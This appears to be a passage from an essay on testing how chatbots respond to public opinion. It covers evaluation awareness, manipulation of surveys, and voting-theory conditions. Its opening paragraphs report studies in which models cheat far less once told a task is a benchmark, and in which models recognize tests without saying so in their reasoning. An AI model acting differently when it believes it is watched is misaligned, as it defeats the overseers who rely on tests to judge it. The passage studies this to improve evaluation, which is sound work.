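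A small experiment found a larger effect from mentioning the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about aims.

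"Evaluation awareness" means recognizing a test, while "evaluation invariance" means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell whether the model behaves better or worse when nobody is testing it.

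Even a comparison between two arms can be distorted if the models recognize that they are being tested. If models in both arms respond more cautiously in a test, a 10-point difference in ordinary use might shrink to 2 points. Recognition can also exaggerate the difference. A model trained on documents about the consultation may recognize a question about the voting age as a check on the new rule, and follow the rule more closely than it would with a user. A long series of contested political questions would probably reveal the test's purpose.

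A better approach is to measure the difference between arms twice, once on test questions and once in realistic conversations. OpenAI's method for the second measurement takes past conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests. A tester could replay the same conversations through the models in every arm.

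Only the developer has recent private conversations, though. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the estimates of how often bad behavior occurred were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That might be accurate enough to detect a large difference between arms, but not a small one. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internals, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

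### When the score becomes a target

If developers compete on a published responsiveness score, they have a reason to make their models respond as strongly as possible. But surveys contain random error, and a steep slope magnifies it. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. One Llama model in Liu and colleagues' experiment had a slope of about 2.3, so a 3-point error could move a model like that by about 7 points. With 100 people, the margin is about 10 points and the model could move by about 23. Users would see the chatbot's behavior change between surveys even if public opinion stayed the same.

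Organized campaigns are a greater danger when anyone can take part. If 400 of 1,000 volunteers want the chatbot to promote a particular diet, support is 40%. A campaign that signs up another 500 supporters raises it to 60%. The letter campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency show that it is easy to recruit this many people.

Choosing participants at random keeps campaigners from enrolling themselves. It doesn't stop them from persuading the people who are chosen, but that is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics. Averaging four separate surveys halves the random error, but the average is slower to reflect real changes in opinion. Neither method guarantees honest answers. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under almost any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, people can sometimes gain by misstating what they want. The exceptions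 are rules that let one voter decide everything and rules that leave part of the decision to chance.

A developer might also raise the score by rewarding the model during training for changing its answers when a prompt reports what the public thinks. The model could then learn to agree with any majority a user mentions, including an invented one. The score would rise, but mostly because the model had become easier to sway.

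### How much responsiveness is desirable?

Two conditions from voting theory help answer these questions. The first, non-imposition, means that every outcome can result from some input. Suppose a developer lets people vote on whether its chatbot should refuse medical questions, give general information or suggest a diagnosis. If the chatbot gives general information however people vote, the developer has imposed the outcome. The process also violates non-imposition if votes can move the chatbot between refusing and giving general information, but even a unanimous vote can't get it to suggest a diagnosis.

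Monotonicity means that more support never hurts an option. Some familiar voting rules violate it, including runoffs in which the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes go to their next choices. If people chose a chatbot's default tone this way, a tone could lose because it gained support.

| Ranking | People at first | After ten people switch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, warm, humorous | 39 | 49 |
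| Warm, humorous, plain | 35 | 25 |
| Humorous, plain, warm | 26 | 26 |

At first, the humorous tone drops out and the plain one wins by 65 to 35. Then ten people who had preferred the warm tone make the plain one their first choice. This added support makes the plain tone lose by 51 to 49, because the warm tone now drops out instead and its remaining votes go to the humorous one.

Training on preferences can go wrong in a similar way. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models on pairs of answers and found that a training step could lower the preferred answer's score. They also proved that, under mild assumptions and for a family of methods that includes DPO, adding a little weight to a preference for one answer over another can't reduce the first answer's lead over the second. But both scores may fall, which can leave a third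 answer with the highest score.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) explains how this can happen in a model that scores answers by their features. In a simplified version, the only feature is the number of caveats, and each caveat initially adds a point. People prefer an answer with one caveat to an answer with three. Training on this preference makes each caveat subtract a point instead, so the preferred answer's score falls from 1 to −1 and the rejected answer's from 3 to −3. An answer with no caveats still scores zero, which is now the highest score, even though no one expressed a preference for it.

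Neither condition is enough without the other. A process that ignores everyone is monotone, because added support never changes the outcome and so never hurts an option. A process that always does the opposite of what a majority wants can satisfy non-imposition, because people could get any outcome by voting against it. A tester can check for both by raising support for an option in steps, up to unanimity, and seeing whether the system ever adopts it and whether behavior ever moves away from it by more than chance would explain. Bachmann and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system violates such conditions, since nobody can expect perfect compliance from a system whose output is partly random.

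Full non-imposition would be a bad goal for a chatbot, because enough votes could then make it help people build biological weapons or insult a religious minority. The people harmed may not have voted, and protecting people from a majority is one of the main purposes of rights. On questions of fact, the best slope is usually zero. If 60% of participants believed the moon landing was fake, the chatbot should still say that it happened.

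The case against fixed limits is that the developer usually sets them. It can present a commercial decision as a safety rule, and outsiders may have no way to contest it. Even at the level where Ovadya and colleagues would make the public's decisions binding, they allow exceptions for what is technically or legally impossible, with a process set up in advance to decide what qualifies. They also warn against giving more power to a process that is unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, since it might bind everyone to a poor decision.

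A reasonable compromise is to publish a short list of fixed limits before the consultation, with a reason for each, and let the public challenge the list through a slower process that requires broader agreement. The tester can then register the predictions that behavior will follow the input on matters such as tone or whether the chatbot volunteers its views, and will stay the same on established facts and protected rights, even when the input is reversed. To discourage the developer from putting every awkward subject on the list, the tester should also report what share of the participants' most important requests the limits exclude.
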